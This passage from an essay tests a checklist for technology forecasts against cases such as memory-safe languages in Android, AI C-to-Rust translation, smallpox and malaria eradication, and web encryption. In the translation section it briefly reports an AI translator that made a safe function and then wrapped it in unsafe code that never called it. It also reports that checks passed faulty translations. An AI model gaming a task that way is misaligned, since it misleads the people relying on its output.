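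When the White House endorsed memory-safe languages in 2024, Alec Muffett, who has worked in computer security since 1988, replied in *This, Too, Shall Pass* that he had already lived through at least two rounds of the claim that such languages would fix everything. Earlier advocates had said that Erlang would let engineers repair machines without stopping them, and that Java could never be unsafe because software would check each program as it loaded.

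He attributes the disappointment to how people adopt technology. In the 1980s, students learned on Sun workstations and took them into Wall Street firms. Later students grew up with Linux and Windows and took those to work, whatever their defects. He expects any new language to last until its admirers become managers and new recruits want something of their own. He advises teaching people how security works.

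Muffett names no forecaster and gives no figures, so his account is weak evidence about how often such forecasts fail. He also doesn't separate how well Java worked from how widely it was adopted. Java did prevent memory errors in programs written in it, but many of the most exposed programs were never written in Java, so on the checklist this is mainly a failure of adoption.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

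Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory errors cause about 70% of serious vulnerabilities. The figure became well known in 2019, when Microsoft engineer Matt Miller reported that memory errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. A year later, Google's Chrome team found much the same share among its own serious bugs. Wallach takes the figure from another Microsoft presentation, from 2023.

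The figure therefore describes large products in C and C++, and an online shop written in Java or Python would have a very different mix of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's share has also changed, and a 2025 US government guide put it at about 50% more recently, according to CPO Magazine. The same guide cited a count by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, in which 75% of the vulnerabilities that attackers had used involved memory errors.

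Judging by that last figure, memory errors seem to do disproportionate harm. Google (2022) reported that they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's 2022 security bulletins but 86% of those with the highest severity rating. A memory error can give an attacker control of a whole process and everything it can access, whereas a flaw in a permission check typically exposes one kind of information.

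### What happened in Android

Android is the best-documented success. Its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, using Java and Kotlin for much of the system and later Rust for the low-level parts. By 2022, most new code in a release was in a memory-safe language. The developers made few changes to the old C and C++ code other than bug fixes.

Google published the number of memory vulnerabilities and their share of the total, from which the number of other vulnerabilities follows approximately:

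| Year | Memory vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Others (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |

The 2024 number is a full-year estimate that Google (2024) made in September, when the count stood at 27. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

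Memory errors can fall as a share of all flaws without a matching fall in the number of memory errors or of flaws overall. Between 2019 and 2022 their share more than halved, but the total number of flaws fell by only about a fifth because other flaws roughly doubled. A phone owner who cared only about the total would have noticed little change. In 2023, a year with unusually many reports, the number of memory errors rose slightly while their share kept falling. Microsoft's drop from 70% to 50% is hard to interpret because a company can also lower the share by finding more flaws of other kinds.

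An auditor should ask for both measures and for severity. On Android, all three improved. By 2024 the total was about half its 2019 level, and dangerous flaws had fallen more sharply than the rest.

### Why changing only new code can be enough

It seems odd that memory errors fell so fast when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that old code gets safer as people find and fix its bugs. Google's argument assumes that they find a steady fraction of the remaining bugs each year. If the average bug survives for *L* years, the fraction left after *t* years is:

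*e*^(−*t*/*L*)

Google uses an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which means people find about a third of the remaining bugs each year. After five years, *e*^(−2), or 13.5%, of the bugs are left, so the code has about 7.4 times fewer bugs per line than when it was new.

Take a program with 1,000 undiscovered memory errors whose developers add 400 more each year. With a 2.5-year average lifetime, people also find 400 a year (1,000 ÷ 2.5), so the stock never shrinks. Now suppose the developers switch to a safe language for all new code, or for enough of it to cut the new errors to 80 a year:

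| Years after the switch | Errors left, none added | Errors left, 80 added a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 670 | 736 |
| 2 | 449 | 559 |
| 5 | 135 | 308 |
| 10 | 18 | 215 |

In this example, no one rewrites any old code. But if even a fifth of the old flow of errors continues, the stock levels off at 200. The calculation supports a large reduction, but eliminating the errors would require the flow to stop completely.

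A more gradual change also works. Google simulated a code base that doubles in size every six years, with new code moving to safe languages over ten years. The amount of unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory vulnerabilities fell because so much of the unsafe code was old.

The average lifetime of a bug makes a large difference. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software whose lifetimes imply that five-year-old code has only 3.4 times fewer bugs per line than new code, so 29% of the old errors would remain after five years. The method also depends on somebody continuing to look for bugs and fix them. Google can pay for this work, but an abandoned library has nobody to do it. Faster discovery, including by AI, would raise the count of reported flaws at first and then bring it down sooner. A few bugs survive far longer than the average, and even one could be dangerous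 in a device such as a hospital infusion pump.

### How much of the fall was due to the languages?

Google warned in 2022 that correlation "doesn't necessarily mean causation." Over the same period, the company had also introduced tools that catch memory errors during testing and on users' phones, and had expanded its fuzz testing. It credited memory-safe languages mainly because other projects had used these tools without a comparable shift.

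As a rough check, the decay formula implies that if Android had added no memory errors after 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024 with the 2.5-year lifetime, or to about 66 with the longer lifetimes from the open-source study. Google projected 36 for 2024. But Android's developers kept adding C++, and until 2024 they added more of it than Rust, so the count fell faster than the change of language alone would predict. Google noticed that Android had done better than its simulation and suggested that work on the safety of the old code might be the reason. Memory-safe languages probably caused much of the fall, but these figures can't separate their effect from that of the other tools.

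Comparing vulnerabilities per line of code in Rust with those in C and C++ gives stronger evidence. By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes the difference as more than a thousandfold, though these figures give a ratio of about 5,000.

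A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain. By standard statistics for rare events, the true figure could be as high as about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still around 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison also favours Rust because its code is newer and people have had less time to search it, and because the historical figure draws on components such as Bluetooth and media software that have long been full of bugs. These differences matter, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of several hundred.

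The single flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads images. Developers caught it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unusable to an attacker. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages, so writing past the end of a block crashes the program. The crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Google has since fixed the reports.

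About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but developers have found one. Vander Stoep thinks this may be because the compiler still makes most of its checks inside unsafe blocks, and because reviewers look at those blocks more carefully.

These results count against part of Muffett's objection. Safe languages greatly reduced one class of flaw in a system that billions of people use, and the improvement lasted for at least six years. He was right that they don't fix everything. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has adopted Rust versions of basic commands for copying and deleting files. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports 44 security advisories for those tools, none of them for a memory error. His prediction about fashion can't be judged yet,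 because Rust's admirers are only now becoming managers.

### The deadline of 1 January 2026

Governments hoped to spread this success more widely. In its February 2024 report *Back to the Building Blocks*, the White House urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages. A senior official told reporters that the move "could become a multi-decade effort", depending on the size of the company, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Calls on Software Devs to go ‘Memory Safe’*. Most people would guess a much shorter timescale from the headlines.

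That October, CISA and the FBI set a nearer date, asking makers of software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to publish a "memory safety roadmap" for their existing products by 1 January 2026. The updated edition of their *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) says a roadmap should explain how the company will remove memory errors from its most important code, such as network-facing code. It exempts products whose support ends before 2030. The guidance called the lack of a roadmap "dangerous" but stated that it "imposes no requirement".

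The request lost some detail as others repeated it. Crouse (2024) explained in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* that these were recommendations, but the headline gave the date for publishing a plan as the date for giving up the two languages. Some companies worried instead about legal liability. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reported that stakeholders saw the guide as a possible first step towards imposing it on software companies.

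It is hard to establish what vendors had published by the deadline, because CISA does not seem to have kept count. A developer who writes as tamnd looked in May 2026 and found no official list of companies that had met it. Some large vendors mentioned roadmaps in their progress reports on a wider security pledge, which by then had about 300 signatories.

F5, which sells equipment and software for managing network traffic, did publish a roadmap. F5 (2026) appeared on 13 February, six weeks after the date, and is about a page long. In it, the company promises to adopt memory-safe languages "where appropriate" for new components or major rewrites. CISA and its partners had earlier asked for phases with dates and outcomes, staff training and a plan for outside code, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*. F5's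 page has no dates or targets and names no product. One vendor can't represent the whole industry, but this example shows that a company could publish very little and still say it had a roadmap.

In August 2026 CISA reviewed two years of vulnerabilities, found that the same classes of error kept recurring, including memory errors, and blamed the culture of software companies. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) notes that the review neither explains why years of voluntary pledges had achieved so little nor answers vendors who fear that "owning security outcomes" means legal liability.

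### Can AI translate the old code?

The decay argument works best for programs with an active owner, which much old software lacks. ITPro's *Most open source projects fail to use memory-safe programming languages* reports that 52% of 172 critical open-source projects contained code in unsafe languages. Wallach quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

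DARPA therefore started TRACTOR, short for "translating all C to Rust". DARPA says the translated code should be as good as what a skilled Rust programmer would write, "thereby eliminating the entire class" of memory vulnerabilities in C programs. Six teams began work in June 2025. Wallach said in early 2026 that it was too soon to name winners or losers.

Mechanical translation from C to Rust has existed for years, but it keeps the C code's patterns. C2Rust, for example, produces Rust that is nearly all unsafe, so the memory errors remain. Large language models do better. Given the faulty password check, Google's Gemini produced short, safe Rust that also handled empty input.

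AI has since made very large rewrites practical. In 2026 AI agents moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, rewriting 535,000 lines in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech. Zig, like C, leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun's creator says many of Bun's bugs were errors safe Rust would have caught. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the original, although people still had to supervise the translation.

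The hard part of translating old C code now is knowing whether the new program does the same thing as the original. Old C code seldom has a specification or thorough tests, so the code itself is the only full record of what it should do. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) compared the published output of eleven AI-based translators with the original programs by running both on the same inputs. The output of all eleven included faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs.

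Some faulty translations are easy to spot. The standard command `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes of a file, but one translation printed the last three lines. Another calculated the third hexagonal number as 9 instead of 15. According to the translator's records, this translation had passed two checks, but as released, one check never reached the step that compares the programs, and the other had no saved inputs for most of them. Overall, the translators' checks accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would have exposed the fault. Of 34 translators that Hassnain surveyed, only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

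Several of the eleven translators date from 2024, and current models would make fewer mistakes. But better models don't fix a faulty check, and Hassnain's tests missed many of the errors he planted to see how well the tests worked, so the true number of defects is probably higher. Most of the defects would be nuisances rather than security holes, but the same kind of mistake in a password check could let an attacker in without any memory error.

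Sometimes it isn't clear what a correct translation would be. If the C program admits anyone who types nine x's, a translation can't be both faithful and safe. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory team that tests TRACTOR's translators considers a silent change in behaviour the worst option but says the best one is unclear. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) also describes a translator that produced a safe version of a function, then wrapped it in unsafe code that redid the whole job without ever calling it. The team calls full automation "aspirational" and thinks human judgement is still essential.

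That judgement may not take very long. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes Rustine, a tool that translates whole projects. Some of the translated programs failed their tests, and developers needed an average of 4.5 hours to finish each of these. IFP, a US think tank, argues that reviewing translations now takes longer than producing them, and proposes translating 100 million lines of critical code. Doing this by hand would cost $100 billion, at $1,000 a line. IFP doubts that the market will pay even a much lower price, because the projects that maintain widely used libraries have very little money for security.

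### What one owner could do

Google decided which languages Android's developers would use for new code, trained them, and built tools to connect Rust with the existing C++ and Kotlin. Better security usually saves money for a software maker's customers, but much of the benefit here went to Google, which had paid for the move to Rust. For changes of similar size, Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than C++, and developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen Rust for easier jobs, though Google limited the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages.

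The checklist shows how different the position is elsewhere:

| Precondition | Android | The wider industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | One company chooses for new code | Thousands of vendors and volunteer projects choose separately |
| Who pays and who benefits | Google pays and gains from faster development | Software makers pay, and users get much of the benefit |
| Shared standards | Google builds the links between languages | Projects can reuse these tools but must fit them to their own code |
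| Existing stock | Old code stays while its bugs decay | Neglected code decays slowly, and AI translations need better checks |
| Maintenance | Paid staff keep finding and fixing old bugs | Many shared libraries have little money or staff |
| Liability or enforcement | Internal review and training | Voluntary roadmaps with no penalty |
| Definition of success | Counts of vulnerabilities by type and severity | No official count even of roadmaps |
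| Adaptation | Other kinds of flaw now make up most of the total | Attackers can turn to injection flaws and stolen passwords |

Google does not control all of Android, because other companies make most of the phones. Vander Stoep says Google is still working with them to make Scudo mandatory. The bulletins count flaws that somebody has found and fixed, but those flaws remain on phones whose manufacturers have stopped sending updates.

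## Testing the diagnosis on forecasts that came true

The cases so far suggest that technologies disappoint when institutions don't supply what the technologies need, but the evidence for this cause is weak because most of the cases are failures. People remember predictions that went embarrassingly wrong, such as Gates's promise about spam, and forget many that came true, because few people look up old forecasts about a problem that has gone away. Anyone looking back at a failure can also find a missing condition, since no large project has everything it needs.

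To test whether a trait explains why forecasts failed, an auditor needs to know how common it was among both failed and successful forecasts. If nine out of ten failed forecasts lacked secure funding, but so did nine out of ten successful ones, the lack of funding doesn't explain the failures.

Hindsight distorts successes too. The World Health Organization (WHO) programme that led the eradication of smallpox was short of money throughout, and WHO had no power to make any country take part. After it succeeded, many people assumed that it had been rich, popular and run like a military campaign. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's 1988 history by Frank Fenner, D. A. Henderson and colleagues, rejects all three assumptions.

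The most useful comparisons are between similar cases that ended differently, such as WHO's global programmes against malaria and smallpox.

### Malaria and smallpox

In 1955, WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, committed itself to eradicating malaria. The programme relied on the insecticide DDT. Most mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on a nearby surface after biting someone, and DDT sprayed on a wall keeps killing them for months. Early results were very good. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the WHO history, reports that in Venezuelan states with reliable records, yearly malaria deaths fell from 173 per 100,000 people in the early 1940s to 2 in 1949.

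The plan amounted to a transformation forecast with a mechanism and a timetable. Teams would spray the inside walls of every building twice a year for three to five years. When cases fell below one per 1,000 people, they would stop routine spraying and look for the remaining infections. After three years without transmission, ordinary health services would take over. The planners expected each country to reach this last stage within six to ten years.

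The programme made good progress at first. Between 1959 and 1966, the share of people in malarious areas living where routine spraying had ended rose from 26% to 59%. Then some countries had to start spraying again, and in 1969 the Assembly accepted that eradication was not feasible everywhere in the near future. *The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands or relatively rich countries.

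The forecast also had a hidden precondition. The "global" programme left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where mosquitoes breed all year in many areas and nobody had shown that eradication could work. WHO said so in 1957 but rarely repeated it.

The intensified smallpox programme began on 1 January 1967 with the goal of eradicating the disease in ten years. At that time smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories, with 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, so the programme missed its deadline by less than ten months.

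#### Differences between the diseases

Mosquitoes had begun to adapt before the malaria programme started, whereas the smallpox virus never became resistant to the vaccine. Scientists found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Greece in 1951, and supporters of eradication cited this as a reason to act quickly, before resistance spread. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes two further adaptations. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided contact with the insecticide, and by 1960 researchers had confirmed that some malaria parasites could survive the drug chloroquine.

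The vaccine also protected people for a long time after a single dose, whereas the malaria plan required six to ten rounds of spraying in every house. Each round was another chance for a family to refuse, a truck to break down or a government to run out of money. By Weinberg's test of counting decisions, the smallpox vaccine resembled the intrauterine device, and DDT resembled the contraceptive pill.

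Smallpox was also much easier to find than malaria. It caused a distinctive rash, and infected people without one did not pass it on. In Indonesia, health workers showed schoolchildren a picture of a child with smallpox and asked where they had seen it. Henderson recalls that the children could often name the village and even the house (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). To find the last cases of malaria, workers had to visit every house each month and take blood from anyone who had recently had a fever.

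Smallpox had no animal host. An earlier campaign against yellow fever had failed because wild animals carried the virus, as researchers in Brazil found in 1932. Animal hosts explain less about the difference between smallpox and malaria, because the main human malaria parasites have no important animal host apart from the mosquito.

#### Differences between the programmes

Malaria had far more money than smallpox. From 1959 to 1966 it received 27.2% of all the funds at WHO's disposal, while smallpox received 0.6%. Governments and agencies spent about $1.4 billion on malaria eradication between 1957 and 1967. *Lessons and Benefits*, also from the WHO history, puts the cost of the smallpox programme from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million in international funds and roughly $200 million from the affected countries. That is about a fifth as much, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. A shortage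 of money therefore can't be the main reason malaria eradication failed and smallpox eradication succeeded. Unsteady funding may still have mattered, because the United States, which had provided more than 85% of the contributions to WHO's special malaria account, stopped paying in 1963.

The malaria programme was also much more rigid. Its leaders believed they already knew all they needed to, so they discouraged research and local changes to the plan. Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria in Mexico, told a meeting at the health ministry in the early 1950s that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and broke it down. Fred Soper, the leading advocate of eradication, put both hands around Downs's neck and shook him. Soon afterwards, Downs's superiors told him his research project was superfluous.

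Surveillance was also weak. Nájera and colleagues write that campaign managers asked for precise rules on when to stop spraying, then treated the expert committee's rough indicators as fixed thresholds. In Sri Lanka, the surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, and a major epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969.

Smallpox eradication staff changed their methods when evidence showed the methods weren't working. In India, reports from clinics arrived too late to be useful, so about 130,000 health workers began periodically searching villages, and eventually every house. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came just over 18 months after the first search.

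Henderson directed the smallpox programme and co-wrote its history, so his account of what it did better than the malaria programme calls for some caution. Nájera, a former WHO official writing about malaria, makes many of the same criticisms, but he draws partly on that history. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reviewed 118 publications on smallpox for lessons about malaria. He also stresses flexible staff and sending resources where they are most needed, but warns that the two diseases spread differently and that no tool against malaria is as good as the smallpox vaccine. Because the diseases and the tools also differed, this comparison can't show how much the smallpox programme's better management contributed.

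### Smallpox before and after 1967

WHO had already tried to eradicate smallpox once. Comparing the two attempts removes most of the biological differences because both targeted the same disease. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the Assembly that the world could be rid of smallpox within ten years. The Assembly agreed to a programme in 1959 but set aside no special funds. For the next seven years, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox eradication. Some countries eliminated the disease, but it remained common across much of Africa and Asia.

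WHO spent about $2.4 million on smallpox from 1959 to 1966, and from 1967 its regular budget provided about that much every year. WHO's smallpox staff grew to 50 in 1967 and later to more than 100. They set up weekly reporting, and special teams went to outbreaks to vaccinate the people around each patient.

The quality of the vaccine improved too. In the 1950s a British scientist, Leslie Collier, had developed a practical way to freeze-dry it that let it survive for more than a month at 37°C. But by 1967 only a few of the more than 40 laboratories making smallpox vaccine used his method, and nobody was checking their work. Perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard that year. WHO arranged independent testing and sent experts to help the laboratories, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.

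This is better evidence that institutions matter than the comparison with malaria, because the virus was the same both times. It is still imperfect, since money, staff, surveillance, better vaccine and a new forked needle all arrived within a few years, and their effects are hard to separate. The needle, available from the late 1960s, needed only a quarter of the usual dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Henderson considered reliable vaccine and better vaccination technique even more important than surveillance. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they set up their surveillance programmes.

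Chance also played a large part. The 1966 resolution to fund the programme needed 58 votes and got 60. If two or three countries had voted differently, the smallpox forecast might now be another example of overconfidence. Henderson said that success "hung in the balance on many occasions", and that unexpected events had helped to rescue the programme. By his count in 2013, smallpox eradication was the only success among seven global eradication programmes.

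### Encrypting the web

Web encryption is closer to software security. When a website uses HTTPS, the browser and the site encrypt what they send each other so that someone who controls the network between them can't read or change it. The site needs a certificate, a digital document the browser uses to confirm which site it has reached. Browsers accept certificates only from trusted organisations called certificate authorities.

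Certificates used to be expensive and awkward to install. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Installing one often took more than an hour, and the site's owner had to repeat the work every year or so.

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work. Researchers at the University of Michigan, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, created it together, hoping to encrypt the entire web.

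Encryption has gone from covering a minority of web browsing to covering nearly all of it. The non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt reported that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide had grown from 39% to over 80% in four years (ISRG, 2019). Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that the share in Chrome had reached 95% to 99% by 2020 and has since levelled off. The two sources may not be measuring the same thing.

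Estimates of HTTPS adoption can depend heavily on the counting method. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and visit the same nine unencrypted sites. One opens each site in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google after each site, and the extra Google loads raise the share to 50%. Felt and colleagues therefore used several measures in Chrome and Firefox and also scanned websites directly. All of these indicated growth, but in early 2017 half of the most popular sites still did not use HTTPS by default.

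#### Who made it happen

Nobody was in charge of the whole move to HTTPS, but a few organisations could each influence millions of sites. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. The White House required federal websites to use HTTPS, and 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that the government had overtaken the private sector. 18F was a government technology team, though it published its data.

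Companies that host websites also switched on encryption for their customers, so a site's owner may have got it without ever hearing about it. Wix, which lets people build sites without programming, turned it on for all its users. One group of hosting businesses had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 27% of the total that Aas and colleagues could reach.

These organisations also had good reasons to act. Let's Encrypt cost only about $3 million to run in 2018, and sponsors paid for it. Hosting companies could offer their customers a better product at almost no extra cost.

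The effects of these measures are hard to separate. Aas and colleagues, who founded Let's Encrypt, credit it with significant growth in HTTPS use. But Chrome's figures had been rising since at least 2014, before Let's Encrypt opened. Popular sites also account for a large share of browsing, and many of them could already afford certificates. Aas and colleagues found that 75% of 94,000 consistently popular sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had previously used HTTPS with another authority. Free certificates probably helped small sites most, while pressure from browsers and search engines may have had more effect on large ones.

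#### The alternative that nobody adopted

DANE, a rival proposal with a similar aim, was published in 2012. It would have let website owners vouch for their own encryption keys through the domain name system, without buying a certificate. By 2019 almost no web servers used it and no major browser supported it.

A website gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it until websites used it. Gates's plan for electronic postage had the same problem. Let's Encrypt avoided it by issuing ordinary certificates, which nearly every existing browser accepted from the first day because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for them. DANE also had technical weaknesses, as Aas and colleagues acknowledge, so adoption may not have been its only problem.

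#### What encryption did not fix

Criminals adapted by getting their own certificates. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019. Encryption protects a password on its way to a site, but it doesn't show whether the site belongs to a thief. A forecast that HTTPS would encrypt nearly all browsing came true, but a forecast that it would make the web safe would have been wrong.

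The remaining few percent have been hard to eliminate. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with a version planned for October 2026.

### All the cases against the checklist

The table below applies the eight-item checklist to each case. A condition counts as met if the case didn't need it. Adaptation counts as met if nobody, and nothing in nature, got around the technology. For the two diseases, "existing stock" means people already infected.

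| Case | Adopters | Payment | Standards | Existing stock | Maintenance | Enforcement | Clear measure | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Partly | Partly | Failed | Failed | Met | Partly | Partly | Failed | Savings far below forecast |
| Spam filters | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Failed | Cleaner inboxes, but spam continued |
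| Formal verification, 1970s | Failed | Failed | Met | Met | Partly | Failed | Partly | Met | Failed |
| Memory safety, wider industry | Partly | Failed | Partly | Failed | Partly | Failed | Failed | Partly | Unfinished |
| Malaria, 1955–69 | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Failed | Partly | Partly | Failed | Regional success, global failure |
| Smallpox, 1959–66 | Partly | Failed | Failed | Met | Failed | Failed | Partly | Met | Limited progress |
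| Smallpox, 1967–77 | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Eradicated |
| Web encryption | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Nearly all browsing encrypted |
| Memory safety, Android | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Large fall in memory errors |

Two conditions, adopters and a clear measure, were fully met in all three successes and in none of the other cases. The finding for adopters is partly circular, because adoption was itself the goal for web encryption, so a successful case could hardly have failed this condition.

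The result for having a clear measure is more informative. Smallpox teams could see where the disease remained and send people there. Google could count Android's memory errors every year, and browser makers could track encrypted page loads. In each case, the people in charge could tell when a method wasn't working. By contrast, nobody has an official count even of companies' plans for memory safety.

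The conditions on shared standards, existing stock and maintenance look helpful but not sufficient. Every success met all three, but each was also met in at least one failure. Mail companies, for example, have kept improving their filters for more than twenty years without stopping spammers from sending.

Generous payment and strong enforcement seem less essential than the earlier cases suggested. The smallpox programme was short of money until the end, and WHO could only persuade governments and offer them modest help. But payment failed completely in three of the unsuccessful cases, so a technology probably needs reliable funding, even if it doesn't need much.

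Adaptation can defeat a technology, as it did with spam and helped to do with malaria. But Dijkstra's forecast about proof failed without any opponent, and the first smallpox programme stalled even though the virus never adapted. An auditor who looked only for opponents that adapt would have missed both problems.

#### How much nine rows can prove

These patterns could easily be partly due to chance. There are 84 ways to choose three cases out of nine, so a condition that was unrelated to success but met in exactly three cases would have a 1 in 84 chance of matching the three successes. With eight such conditions, the chance that at least one would match is about 9%.

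Even that figure is too favourable. The rows are not independent, since two concern smallpox and two concern memory-safe languages. They also aren't a random sample, because well-documented cases are easier to study and historians are more likely to write about successes that make good stories. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how each case ended, and may mark a condition as met because the project succeeded. The option of marking "partly" makes this easier to do. A fairer test would have people mark the conditions from documents written before the outcome was known.

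### Was technical difficulty the real cause?

A sceptic could explain most of the table without mentioning institutions. On this view, smallpox was easy to eradicate, malaria was hard, and good management looks important only because easy projects run smoothly. Governments are also more willing to fund projects that already seem to be working.

Technical difficulty is probably the better explanation for malaria in tropical Africa. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes elimination there as impossible with the tools available at the time. A more flexible programme with better surveillance might have prevented the epidemic in Sri Lanka, but it would still have lacked a tool good enough for places where mosquitoes breed all year. Technical difficulty also explains much of the failure of Dijkstra's forecast, since proofs took an enormous amount of skilled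 labour until AI began to write them.

The results within the malaria programme are harder to interpret. Countries used much the same insecticide and the same plan, yet only some eliminated the disease. Nájera and colleagues point out that many of the successful countries already had long-running control programmes and rural health services, which favours the institutional explanation. But these countries also had less malaria to begin with. *A sticky situation* adds that other changes at the time, such as economic development, may have caused part of the decline. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* combines the two explanations, calling eradication technically unfeasible in sub-Saharan Africa and arguing that gains elsewhere could not last without good public health services.

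The sceptic has more trouble explaining cases where the technical problem stayed roughly the same but the result changed. Smallpox was no easier to catch or cure in 1967 than in 1959. Rust prevents the same errors in a small company's code as in Android's. DANE and Let's Encrypt both offered website owners a way to avoid paying for certificates, but only Let's Encrypt worked with the browsers people already had. Each result has another possible explanation, since the smallpox programme got a better needle, Google has unusually skilled engineers and DANE had flaws of its own. But these explanations differ, and it would be a coincidence if they accounted for all three results.

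The evidence supports the limited claim that technical difficulty determines whether the available tools can solve a problem, while institutions affect whether and when they do. For example, smallpox was eradicated more than 175 years after Edward Jenner showed that vaccination could prevent it.

An auditor has to judge the technical part first, and a laboratory result or a trial in a favourable place is a poor guide to it. The planners of malaria eradication had both kinds of evidence. Henderson advised against launching any eradication programme without first succeeding in a significantly large demonstration area. The smallpox programme did this early, in a group of West African countries with some of the world's highest rates of the disease and some of its weakest health services.

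## How to turn a list of preconditions into a probability

A long list of preconditions can make any forecast look doubtful, so an auditor estimates the chance that each condition will hold, combines the estimates, and compares the result with how often similar forecasts have come true. Some people leave conditions out, which makes the forecast look too likely, and others multiply so many cautious guesses that it looks almost impossible.

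### Multiplying the conditions

If a forecast comes true only when every condition on the list holds, its probability is:

*P*(all hold) = *P*(*C*₁) × *P*(*C*₂ given *C*₁) × *P*(*C*₃ given *C*₁ and *C*₂) × …

The word "given" means that the auditor judges each condition assuming the earlier ones have already held. For electronic health records, the auditor asks how likely hospitals are to connect their systems if 90% of them have bought a system. The probability may be quite different if few have.

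A forecast might depend on five conditions, each with a probability of 0.8. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If either all five hold or none do, perhaps because they all depend on the same law passing, the chance is 0.8.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is an even chance that the government will support the technology, and that each condition has a probability of 0.95 with support and 0.65 without it. Each still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chance that all five hold is now ½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵, or 0.44. An auditor who learned that the first four had held should give the fifth a probability of about 0.9, because four successes suggest the government did support the technology.

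The problem might also end in some other way. To include a second route, the auditor adds the chance that it works when the first one fails:

*P*(either route) = *P*(first) + [1 − *P*(first)] × *P*(second given that the first fails)

If an independent second route has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, the forecast in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.53.

### Which condition deserves research

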